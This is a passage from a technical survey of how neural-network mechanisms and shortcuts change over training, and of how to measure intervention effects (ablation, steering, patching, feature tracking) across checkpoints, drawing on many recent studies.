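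The same rule works poorly with the fewest and the most tasks in the table. With one, two or four tasks, it selects a network trained for at most 40 steps. The general solution never formed in these runs, and the nearly random starting weights happened to have a lower loss on new tasks than any later checkpoint. With 512 tasks, the network stayed at ridge for the remaining 115,600 steps, so its lowest OOD loss is one point on a plateau and doesn't mark a change of mechanism.

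The evidence that these networks use ridge regression is behavioural, since Carroll and colleagues compared only the networks' outputs with those of the two formulas. They caution that the match may not hold for every input, and suggest using mechanistic interpretability in future work to find out what the transformers compute. They trained this network only once for each M, though they repeated the experiments with three smaller architectures.

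### Why a general solution can come first and then fade

Ridge has a higher training loss than dMMSE, so it may seem odd that the networks approach it at all. Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity, borrowed from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, the evidence for ridge over dMMSE is roughly

ln(odds) = (extra complexity of dMMSE) × ln n − (extra loss of ridge) × n

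Here complexity means the local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count. The first term grows much more slowly than the second, so the odds favor the simpler solution at first and the more accurate one later. If dMMSE had an extra complexity of 10 and ridge an extra loss of 0.01 per example, the odds would favor dMMSE after about 9,100 examples. Halving the extra loss would postpone this to about 19,800. With more training tasks, the two solutions make more similar predictions and the gap in loss shrinks, which fits the later minima in the table.

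The formula is only an analogy, however, because training by gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. Measurements give it some support. The estimated complexity of the networks that end at dMMSE rises with M and passes that of ridge at about the values of M where the temporary approach to ridge begins. The evidence within individual runs is weaker. Complexity jumps near the lowest OOD loss for some of the smaller values of M, but the jump is faint or missing for larger ones. The formula also implies that networks should always move from ridge to dMMSE eventually, yet those trained on 362 or more tasks never did in 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues discuss limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible reasons, but leave the question open.

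A related account treats each checkpoint as a mixture of the two solutions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three problems: linear regression, a classification task, and estimating the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. For each problem they wrote down a memorising predictor, which assumes that the task is one of those in training, and a generalising predictor, which assumes that it comes from the wider distribution behind them. They model the network's output as

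w × (memorising prediction) + (1 − w) × (generalising prediction)

where w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) and

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much higher the generalising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and C is the extra complexity of the memorising predictor. Fitting the formula to checkpoints from 11 runs gives the constants α and γ, and a third constant inside C that sets the weight on complexity.

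With only those three constants and without using the network's weights, the formula closely reproduced the network's outputs. It explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression problem, matched 92% of the classifications, and had a mean rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs in the urn problem.

In this model, w is never exactly zero, so even the most general checkpoint partly memorises. If the mixture at a peak is fairly even, the researcher may need two explanations for that checkpoint, and an intervention on one component may affect only one of the two strategies. But a mixture in the outputs does not prove that the network contains two separate mechanisms. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula on sequences from the training tasks and left extending it to OOD tests for later, so they did not measure w at an OOD peak.

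The formula also predicts when memorising overtakes generalising:

N* = [C / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of complexity to loss would quadruple N*. With enough training tasks, ΔL becomes very small and N* can become longer than any practical run. A network may therefore show no decline only because training ended before N*, in which case its peak and final checkpoints are the same.

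Changing the training data can prevent the decline. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the loss of in-context learning in one setting to a second strategy that the data favoured in the long run. When the researchers matched the examples in the input to those in the query, the data no longer favoured that strategy, and in-context learning persisted.

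### Using the shortcut least

In the two-weight run, the classifier does not use the shortcut until after epoch 2. At the peak, ablating the shortcut raises accuracy by 7.4 points. The early checkpoints, whose core weight is still small, use the shortcut least.

Epochs 2 and 10 have almost the same score on the flipped test, 83.9% and 84.0%, but their mechanisms differ. At epoch 2, the output depends only on the wording, which the model uses only moderately well. At epoch 10, the wording has much more influence, but the capitals cancel most of the benefit. A researcher could easily tell these checkpoints apart with a single ablation, but not from the flipped-test scores alone.

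The result also depends on the kind of OOD test. On a shortcut-removed test with a truly neutral letter case, the capitals don't push the output in either direction, so accuracy is Φ(a). This accuracy never falls because the core weight never falls, so it peaks at the last epoch. That checkpoint gets 99.8% on the shortcut-removed test and 25.6% on the flipped one. It depends on the capitals more than any other checkpoint in the run, yet a researcher using only the shortcut-removed test would choose it as the most robust.

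In an experiment on stored facts, Zhang and Chen (*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, 2026) measured how much a network relied on a competing route at two points in training. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with two kinds of sentence. Some state a single fact, such as who a's mother is. Others combine two facts, such as where a's mother was born, and the network has to work out who the mother is without writing her name.

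The language describes two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The training data include all the single facts from both worlds, but two-fact sentences only from the first. The OOD test consists of two-fact questions about the second world, so the network has seen both facts it needs but has never had to combine facts about those entities. These questions contain no cue that favors a wrong answer, so this is not a shortcut-flipped test.

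A standard eight-layer transformer and two existing designs that run their layers twice never answered more than 1.2% of the OOD questions correctly. Zhang and Chen therefore built their own networks, which also run the same layers twice but carry the intermediate entity, here the mother, from the first pass to the second. One of these, Baton-Q, has an unintended second route to the answer. When a sentence states a single fact, the first pass can compute the answer and store it where the second pass can copy it.

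Copying gives the right answer for single facts, so once the model copies, single facts from the second world no longer train the second pass to look up an answer itself. The second pass must do this lookup to answer the OOD questions. To measure the copying, Zhang and Chen wrote the answer to a different fact into the storage slot after the first pass and counted how often the final output changed to match it.

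In four runs trained to predict only the answers, the share of outputs that followed the slot rose from between 24% and 43% at epoch 500 to at least 98% by epoch 3,000. OOD accuracy in these runs peaked at 78% to 91%, then fell to between 6% and 56%. When Zhang and Chen hid the slot from the second pass during training, final OOD accuracy was higher, at between 44% and 95%, which is good evidence that copying contributed to the decline.

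The copied answer is correct for single facts in both worlds, so it is not a shortcut in the same sense as the capitals. Still, the experiment shows that a network can use a competing route for part of its answers long before that route takes over. Zhang and Chen report the copying at only two epochs, so the experiment does not show how much each network copied at its peak.

### From the peak to the final model

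If the onset of the invented shortcut moves from epoch 2 to epoch 12 and everything else stays the same, the peak coincides with the onset. By epoch 12 the core weight is growing by only 0.05 per epoch, so accuracy starts to fall as soon as the shortcut weight begins to grow by 0.2 per epoch. At the peak checkpoint, the classifier gets 99.7% of the flipped reviews right, and ablating the shortcut changes nothing.

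This time, the peak model does use the shortcut least. A researcher who studied only that model would correctly report that the capitals have no effect on it, but would be wrong to say the same of the final model. At epoch 20, the final model's flipped-test accuracy is 91.1%, and ablating the shortcut raises it by 8.8 points.

The epoch of the peak is also a poor guide to when the shortcut appeared. With these growth rates, out-of-distribution accuracy peaks at epoch 5.5 if the shortcut appears before then, and as soon as the shortcut appears if that happens later.

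A fall after the peak also doesn't prove that a shortcut has grown, because the core mechanism may have weakened instead. If b stayed at zero and a fell, the flipped-test curve could look the same, but ablating the shortcut would not restore accuracy.

Zhang and Chen looked for the source of a decline in another of their networks, Baton-Q₀, which cannot copy its own answer in this way. They trained six copies to predict every word, as ordinary language models do. They divided the OOD questions in half, chose the best saved snapshot on one half and measured its accuracy on the other. The chosen snapshots scored 53% to 99%, and each was between 7 and 55 points above its run's average over the last 500 epochs. With 1,000 questions in each half, most of these gaps are too large to be due to luck.

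Part of the mechanism remained intact. Zhang and Chen examined 18 runs at epoch 3,000, including 12 with altered training targets. In 17 of them, the first pass still found the right intermediate entity for at least 86% of the OOD questions, and all 18 networks still got every individual fact about the second world right. Writing the right entity into the network by hand raised OOD accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

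The loss was in the second step, from the intermediate entity to the final answer. In the six runs with ordinary targets, average OOD accuracy fell from 61% at epoch 2,000 to 43% at epoch 3,000. When Zhang and Chen read the answer just before the last feed-forward layer (a layer that processes each position in the text separately), accuracy fell from 50% to 32% over the same period. Much of the loss therefore arose before that layer, which suggests that the second step had weakened. The last feed-forward layer also did something closer to an override, turning between 5% and 57% of the answers that were correct before it into wrong ones, depending on the run.

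In this case, a description of the first step based on the peak checkpoint would still be largely right for the final model, but a description of the second step would not. Peak accuracy doesn't show which findings will still hold at the end of training.

Zhang and Chen also tested whether the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, caused the decline. They restarted four runs from epoch 2,000 with one setting changed. These runs had altered training targets, which spread the probability evenly over the possible next words wherever the facts did not determine the next word. The table gives the average OOD accuracy over the last 500 epochs.

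| Run | Nothing changed | No weight decay | Learning rate held constant | Smaller steps when gradients are small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 93% | 88% | 83% |
| 2 | 63% | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| 3 | 82% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| 4 | 70% | 42% | 67% | 89% |

Turning off weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, helped the first two runs considerably but lowered the fourth by 28 points. The branch with nothing changed reproduced its original run exactly, so the differences in each row come from the changed setting. No setting removed the decline in all four runs. With four runs and mixed results, the smaller differences between settings are weak evidence.

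Changing what the network had to predict had a larger effect. In a two-fact sentence, the network normally has to predict the second relation ("birthplace") right after the description of the intermediate entity ("a's mother"). Removing this target from the altered training kept final OOD accuracy at 99% or above in all six runs. In ordinary training, the same change raised the average only from 49% to 61%, so other targets must contribute there. Zhang and Chen say they do not know how these targets change the second step.

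A small language model allows a more direct comparison of peak and final checkpoints. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories. They tracked its performance on sets of held-out items that they call probes, which are tests of behaviour rather than classifiers trained on activations. On three of the eight probes of sentence structure, accuracy peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in all five runs.

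| Probe | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Ordering adjectives | 89% | 64% |

These are held-out probes with no planted shortcut, so the results demonstrate temporary abilities and not the growth of a shortcut.

Li and Sreedhar then trained two more models and patched activations between the peak and final checkpoints of each run to locate the collapse in sentence endings. In both models, the effect came from the first three blocks of layers. The effect was 38.3 percentage points in one model, with a z-score of 2.85, and 23.3 points in the other, with a z-score of 1.83, which is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

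Li and Sreedhar also ablated individual attention heads in the final models. Removing some heads improved performance on one probe and reduced it on another. This would not be expected if the heads had simply deteriorated, and Li and Sreedhar suggest that training had given them a new function. If so, a head identified at the peak may still be important at the end of training, but for a different behaviour.

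Li and Sreedhar present these results as a source of hypotheses, drawn from one small scale. In each of the two models, ablation identified one head as critical for sentence endings, but it was the first head of the first block in one model and the second head of that block in the other. The mechanism's location therefore differed between training runs, even at the same kind of peak.

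## Measuring an intervention's effect at every checkpoint

Li and Sreedhar patched activations between the peak checkpoint and the final one, which helps show where the two differ but not how the change came about. To measure an effect trajectory, E(t), researchers repeat one intervention at every saved checkpoint and record the change in the output measure, averaged over the same inputs each time. If the intervention ablates the shortcut and the measure is flipped-test accuracy, E(t) is how much accuracy the network gains at that point in training when the shortcut is removed.

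### Running the sweep

The trajectory procedure outlined earlier needs some further steps in practice. For the sentiment classifier, the researcher would also:

1. Split the reviews, using one part to find directions and the other to measure effects.
2. Fix the layer, the strength of the intervention and the rule for finding the direction.
3. Repeat the measurement with random directions at each checkpoint to get a control curve.
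4. Resample the reviews to put an interval around each point of both curves.

The curve describes training only if the weights are all that changes between checkpoints, so the software has to stay the same too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) runs both the ablated and the normal model through the same modified code, so that a quirk of the code can't be mistaken for an effect of the ablation. It computes its intervals by resampling whole questions, because each question appears in five related conversations. Likewise, the researcher should keep the two versions of each review together when resampling, as when splitting the data.

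The control has to match the intervention. For steering, a random vector of the same length is a reasonable choice. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) uses one in its study of how readily a cue in the prompt sways a language model. Ablation removes whatever lies along a direction, so the control direction should match the original in how much the activations vary along it, rather than in length. Activations vary very little along most random directions, so *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) also ablates random directions along which they vary about as much as along the direction of interest. For patching, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) has two controls. One patches the same attention heads from a prompt with the same rule but different words, and the other patches an equal number of unrelated heads.

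Researchers studying a single model often keep only the items that the intact model answers correctly. On a trajectory, this filter selects different items at each checkpoint, mostly easy ones at first, so the curve can rise simply because harder reviews have entered the average. It is safer to keep every item or use one fixed subset for the whole run.

Some published checkpoint sweeps are coarse. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies activation patching to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. The gap between the last two covers 93% of the run, and a change that appears between them could have happened at any point in it.

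### Frozen and refitted directions

A researcher can find the capitals direction once and use it at every checkpoint, or find it again at each one. Using the same direction keeps the intervention identical, but the feature's direction may be different at other checkpoints.

In a simple case, capitals shift the activations along one direction, later layers read the shift along that same direction, and the frozen direction is now at an angle θ to that direction. Ablating the frozen direction then removes only cos²θ of the capitals' influence on the output, and steering along it keeps cos θ of its original effect. At 60 degrees, ablation removes a quarter of the influence and steering has half its original effect, even though the network uses the capitals as much as before.

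*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports angles of this size between directions in a language model before and after a round of reinforcement learning. A probe could still distinguish reasoning from factual recall afterwards, but the average cosine between the old and new directions separating them was only about 0.45. By the calculation above, ablating the old direction would reveal about 20% of the influence.

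Refitting solves this problem but creates another, because it always returns a direction, even when the network has not learned the feature. In an exploratory post, Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of the language model OLMo 3 7B. Even near the random starting weights, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. When the test prompts used different words for the same content, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The evidence is informal, and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models, but the results are consistent with the refitted direction following vocabulary at first and something closer to meaning only later.

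Choosing examples carefully can limit this risk. If the researcher fits the direction to the difference between negative and positive reviews, the direction will mix wording with letter case, in proportions that change during training. Fitting it to pairs of reviews that differ only in letter case avoids the mixture. The network still may not use the direction, so the intervention has to test whether it does.

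Plotting the effect for both the frozen and the refitted direction makes sense. If the two curves agree, the choice matters little. If the frozen curve falls towards the control while the refitted one stays high, the feature has probably rotated, and the cosine between refitted directions at neighbouring checkpoints should show it. If the refitted direction changes abruptly between two checkpoints, the researcher should check that it still responds to the same inputs before joining the points into one curve.

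A compromise is to estimate how the activation space has rotated and apply the same rotation to the old direction. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends this for moving steering vectors between separately trained networks, where an unrotated vector could have the opposite of its intended effect. Between checkpoints, a researcher could fit the rotation on ordinary reviews and apply it to the capitals direction instead of searching for that direction again. This would work only if the change between checkpoints is close to a rotation.

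### Following many features through training

Researchers can track a large set of directions instead of just one. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, often respond to recognisable kinds of text.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. They ran the same 20,000 text positions through every checkpoint and matched the features whose activations correlated most strongly between neighbouring checkpoints, with a minimum correlation of 0.5. Two features therefore count as the same if they respond to the same text, even when they point in different directions.

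They called features "persistent carriers" if they remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. They then ablated all the carriers in a model together, across the four layers, and compared the increase in loss with the increase from ablating similar numbers of other features. The table shows the increase in nats, the unit of the training loss, with 95% intervals.

| Features ablated together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
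|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Equally broad but less persistent features | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Stecher and colleagues conclude that the carriers matter far more than any comparison group. The results from the larger model support this well, but in the smaller one, the intervals for carriers and less persistent features overlap a good deal. Ablating features one at a time had shown no clear difference between broad and narrow ones, so the contrast depends on removing them together.

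They also repeated the joint ablation over training. The carriers' effect rose in the smaller model, apart from a dip at step 120,000, and was high throughout in the larger one. However, the definition of a carrier uses the later checkpoints, so the curve covers only features already known to survive and gives little information about what a typical early feature does.

In their data, the carriers at step 1,000 already responded to much the same text as they would at the end of training, but their directions were close to random. Giving the final carriers their frozen step-1,000 directions raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing them altogether.

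Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid the matching step by training one dictionary on all checkpoints at once. Their tool, a cross-snapshot crosscoder, computes a single list of feature activations f(x) for each piece of text x, then reconstructs the activations of every checkpoint from it:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

reconstruction of aₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ

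Here aₜ(x) is the network's activation at checkpoint t, Eₜ and Dₜ are learned matrices for that checkpoint, b and cₜ are constants, and σ sets most features to zero. Each feature has one activation for all checkpoints but a separate direction in each Dₜ. Training penalises long directions, so a feature's direction should have almost zero length at any checkpoint where the feature is absent.

Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the random starting weights, while most others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions from before that step were nearly at right angles to those from after it, and the directions turned more slowly from then on. A direction taken from the final model would therefore be almost useless for intervening on the earliest checkpoints, whatever those checkpoints computed.

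The length of a feature's direction indicates whether a checkpoint encodes the feature, but not whether the output depends on it. To test that dependence, Ge and colleagues estimated each feature's influence on several tasks and then ablated the most influential ones. Removing a few dozen was enough to disrupt performance across the checkpoints. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features each had the largest influence on the verb at different points in training. The influence of any one of them would therefore decline at some point, even as the model continued to predict the right verb.

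A crosscoder's feature activations combine information from all 32 checkpoints, which complicates using them to date when a feature appears. A feature can be active on a text because of information from a much later checkpoint. The feature's direction at the early checkpoint should then be short, indicating that the feature is missing there, but a separate probe trained only on that checkpoint would be a useful check.

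### Accuracy or logit margin

Even with a perfect intervention, the shape of the curve can depend on the output measure. A logit is the raw score a network gives a possible answer, and the logit margin is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive.

Take the earlier two-weight classifier, but hold its core weight at 3, reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.5, and let the shortcut weight grow by 0.2 in every epoch from the start. On the flipped test, ablating the shortcut then has these effects:

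| Epoch | Effect on the margin | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 points |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 97.7 |

The shortcut grows at a constant rate, and the margin follows it exactly. But accuracy barely moves for ten epochs and then collapses over the next ten. If the preset onset threshold were five points of accuracy, the researcher would conclude that the shortcut began at epoch 11.

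Some jumps are not artefacts of this kind. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found abrupt changes in the training of the language model BERT that remained when they used continuous measures instead of accuracy. A jump that appears in both accuracy and the margin is more likely to reflect a real change in the network.

A measure can also fail to show an effect because it is already at its maximum or minimum. In one task in *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact* (2026), the system succeeded in all 21 trials without intervention, so no intervention could raise its success rate, but a continuous measure still responded in both directions. When a researcher can observe only how often a behaviour occurs, log-odds make changes near 0% and 100% easier to see. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) converts behaviour probabilities to log-odds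 and measures their slope against the intervention's strength. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so this method needs enough trials or a small correction.

Changes in the margin can also be hard to compare across checkpoints, because networks often become more confident during training and all their margins grow. An effect of 2 may be most of the margin at an early checkpoint and a small part of it later. The same problem arises between models. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judged statements true or false. They replaced the activations of one or two important neurons with those from the opposite kind of statement. The total margin fell by 4.1 in the Llama model and by 10.3 in the Qwen model, but these falls were 53% and 55% of the original margins.

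Reporting the share alongside the raw effect deals with this for most of a run. At the start, when the margin is close to zero, the share is unstable and the raw effect is more reliable.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation and steering can give different curves for the same feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) links ablation to necessity on a given set of inputs and steering to sufficiency in a given context. It adds that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature.

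At early checkpoints, steering can produce a behaviour that the model rarely shows on its own. *Many Biases, One Circuit* computes the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base model, then adds this vector to the base model. At one layer, the vector raised the rate at which the base model followed biasing cues from 0.18 to 0.87 on items not used to compute it, while a random vector of similar length left the rate at 0.18. The base model could therefore already produce the biased behaviour in response to the vector, although it rarely did so without it. If steering were measured at every checkpoint from the base model onward, the steered rate would be high from the start, well before the model had learned the behaviour.

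*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a similar but weaker result. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised a model's score from 0.467 to 0.759. Steering the untrained model along the relevant direction raised it to 0.584, or 40% of the gain. But at that strength, steering changed the model's other outputs by more than the study's limit. The strongest steering within the limit recovered 35% of the gain.

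For the sentiment classifier, an early rise in the steering curve would mean that later layers can already respond to a capitals signal. The ablation curve tracks whether the model uses this signal. If it rises only several epochs later, a plausible explanation is that the earlier layers had not yet started to send the signal.

Patching falls between the two. It keeps activations more realistic than a large steering vector does, but even if the patch changes the label, the network may have other ways of reaching the same answer.

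### What a single ablated direction leaves behind

An ablation curve can also understate use, because the information can remain after a direction is removed. Jiang trained small networks of five types on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones, combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The common practice is to fit a probe, ablate its direction and record the fall in accuracy. Jiang then fitted a second probe to the ablated activations. In 58 of 60 cases, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's.

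Jiang explains this with a two-dimensional example. Suppose a layer stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads the second copy. The network's accuracy will collapse if later layers use the first copy and stay the same if they use the second. Either way, the researcher hasn't tested whether the network needs y.

To remove more of the information, Jiang fitted a probe, deleted its direction, fitted another, and continued until no linear probe beat chance or the set reached its limit of 100 directions. On the first two tasks, ablating one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Ablating the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Ablating random sets of the same size removed less than 4%.

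Jiang regards this as a proper test of necessity, but the erasure was often incomplete. In one type of network, a new probe could still tell odd from even with 86% accuracy after 100 deletions. The large drops therefore support a slightly narrower claim, that the networks needed the deleted directions. One small network still solved the task after losing all linearly readable trace of the answer at the tested layer.

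Deleting many directions also lowers accuracy even when the directions are random. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 removed between 31% and 64% of the above-chance accuracy. Jiang therefore compared the networks at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% with the chosen directions and 4% with random ones. The number of deleted directions should likewise be the same at every checkpoint in a trajectory. If the researcher deletes 10 directions at one checkpoint and 60 at another, because the probe takes that many to fail, part of the difference in effect will come from the number deleted.

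The layer sweeps in *Refit the Probe* give another reason to fix choices in advance. In three language models fine-tuned on the bracket task, the layer where a probe read the answer best was never the layer where ablating the probe's direction did the most harm. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but ablation caused the largest drop at layer 7, 30 points compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In Mamba-130M, a model of another type, the two peaks were at layers 23 and 19. The drops varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points in Pythia-160M, so the exact layer numbers deserve less weight than the finding that the two layers differ.

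Choosing the layer by probe accuracy would also introduce sudden jumps into a trajectory. In Jiang's smallest Mamba networks, two layers tied at 100% probe accuracy on the bracket task. Ablation reduced performance by 12% to 14% in one layer and had no effect in the other, so the result depended on which layer was chosen. If the chosen layer changed between two checkpoints of the sentiment classifier, the effect would seem to appear or vanish suddenly. The researcher should use the same layer throughout or plot every layer.

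### Redundant pathways

The redundancy that Leavitt and Morcos warned about can hide almost all of an ablation's effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in the language model GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Three attention heads contribute much of this ability, yet ablating them changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

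To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much a component's ablation effect grows once the main heads are gone:

growth(u) = effect of ablating u with the main heads ablated − effect of ablating u with them intact

Ranking the other heads by this growth identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss caused similar damage did not reveal the backups.

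If a backup forms late in training, ablating the main heads would have less effect at later checkpoints, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using them. Also plotting the effect of ablating the main heads and the backup together would help avoid this mistake. If the separate effects fall while the joint effect holds steady, the mechanism has become more redundant rather than less important.

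Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty, since one concept may be spread over several features. *Many Are My Names* (2026) chooses steering over ablation for this reason. Because steering pushes activations outside their usual range, the paper interprets only the direction and consistency of the effects, not their size. That would seriously limit a trajectory study, which needs to measure the size of the effect at each checkpoint.

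Researchers disagree about what compensation is. Gong and colleagues describe dormant components that become active when the main ones fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts were already active and opposing the main signal, and that ablation only removes the signal they oppose. To test this, they weakened the main signal in stages. The response of a part that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise, whereas the response of a part that constantly opposes the signal should follow a straight line. In 68 of the 81 directions they tested, the response had a clear slope, and lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted those at two intermediate strengths fairly well. They had selected directions with an obvious link to truth or falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Both accounts lead to the same warning about single ablations for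 researchers plotting a trajectory.

The staged interventions also exposed a problem with the usual ways of ablating. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a review in capitals and 1 on the same review in lower case. Setting the neuron to zero changes its activation by 3, which is 1.5 times the difference the capitals made. If the activations at a later checkpoint are 3 and 0, setting the neuron to zero changes its activation by exactly that difference. E(t) can therefore change because the relative size of the intervention changed, even if the rest of the network responds to the neuron in the same way. Replacing the activation with its lower-case value at every checkpoint keeps the intervention equal to the difference the capitals made.

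*Features have life history* describes its joint ablation inconsistently, in one place as setting features to zero and in another as replacing them with their average. These interventions differ in strength, so the choice could affect the shape of the paper's curve over training.

### Intervening while the network is still learning

All of these measurements use saved checkpoints and don't change the training run. An effect trajectory can therefore show when the network depended on something, but researchers have to change the training to find out what would have happened if the network had never learned it.

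| Design | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Ablation at one checkpoint | The output depends on the ablated part, for these inputs |
| Steering at one checkpoint | The added vector is enough to change the output, whether or not the network normally produces it |
| Patching at one checkpoint | The patched activation carries information that can change the output |
| The same intervention at every checkpoint | The effect grew, shrank or stayed level in this run |
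| Suppression throughout training | Under this training method, preventing the structure changes what the network learns |
| Suppression for part of training | The timing of the structure affects what the network learns later |

Chen and colleagues made the case for the last two designs. Some of BERT's attention heads focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. Although this order suggests that the heads made the grammatical ability possible, both could have had a common cause, and across training runs the strength of this attention did not correlate with the model's abilities. Ablating the heads in the finished model would not settle the question either, because a structure may be necessary for learning a skill but not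 for using it, or the reverse.

They therefore added a term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatical neighbours)

A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative one promotes it. When the attention was suppressed throughout training, the jump in grammar scores did not occur, which is good evidence that the model needed the attention pattern to learn grammar in this setting. The penalty acts on all attention between grammatical neighbours, so it may also have blocked other uses of that attention.

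Promoting the pattern throughout training helped early on but made the model worse later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The worst time to lift the suppression was around step 6,000, when models trained without the pattern were starting to adopt another strategy. Ablating saved checkpoints could not have revealed this sensitive period or the one that Ranadive and colleagues found for class-selective neurons.

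A network that is still learning can also work around the intervention. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. They penalised the classifier's reliance on the background along one internal direction. When that direction stayed fixed, the network learned to represent the background along another, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the direction periodically helped, but the reliance could grow again if the updates were too far apart.

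The background still predicted every training label, so training continued to reward its use wherever the penalty did not apply. Training would probably reward the use of capitals in the sentiment data in the same way. If the effect along the original, penalised direction then stayed flat across checkpoints, that would be weak evidence that the classifier had stopped using letter case. The researcher would also need to refit the direction at each checkpoint and measure accuracy on the flipped test, where a rebuilt shortcut would still cause errors.

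## Dating the formation of a shortcut

When a shortcut forms during training, a researcher might want to date any of three events:

- The network encodes the shortcut, so a probe can read it from the activations.
- The network uses the shortcut, so changing it in the activations changes the output.
- The shortcut lowers OOD accuracy, so the network gets fewer items right on a stated shifted test than it would without the shortcut.

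A network can't use a feature until it encodes it, and the feature can't cause errors until it influences the output. All three can begin at the same time. If a researcher finds that the shortcut is lowering accuracy at epoch 6, the network must have been using it by then, but it may have started much earlier.

Knowing when a model first encoded a feature often does little to explain how the shortcut formed. Letter case is visible in the text, so a probe could probably detect it in the sentiment classifier's activations before any training. Ge and colleagues likewise found that some features already existed in Pythia's random starting weights.

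The date at which accuracy suffers depends heavily on the definition. Several reasonable definitions give very different dates in the invented run with two weights, where the classifier starts to use the capitals at epoch 2 and letter case points to the wrong label in every review of the flipped test.

| Event | Epoch |
|---|---|
| ID accuracy is five points above flipped-test accuracy | 2.7 |
| Ablating the shortcut raises flipped-test accuracy by five points | 3.6 |
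| Flipped-test accuracy starts to fall | 5.5 |
| Flipped-test accuracy is five points below its peak | 9.5 |
| Flipped-test accuracy drops below 50% | 16.4 |

The gap between ID and flipped-test accuracy opens while flipped-test accuracy is still rising. On a shortcut-removed test with a truly neutral letter case, none of the corresponding events would happen within the 20 epochs. These events are all dated by when they occur in training, whereas *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) locates the "lock-in" of a visual cue at a particular layer of a finished image classifier.

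### Use without errors

A shortcut can affect the output without causing a single error, as Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows with a classifier that has only two inputs. The core feature Z, the shortcut S and the label Y each take the value +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of

w_Z × Z + w_S × S

If the shortcut's correlation with the label is ρ, the two agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2.

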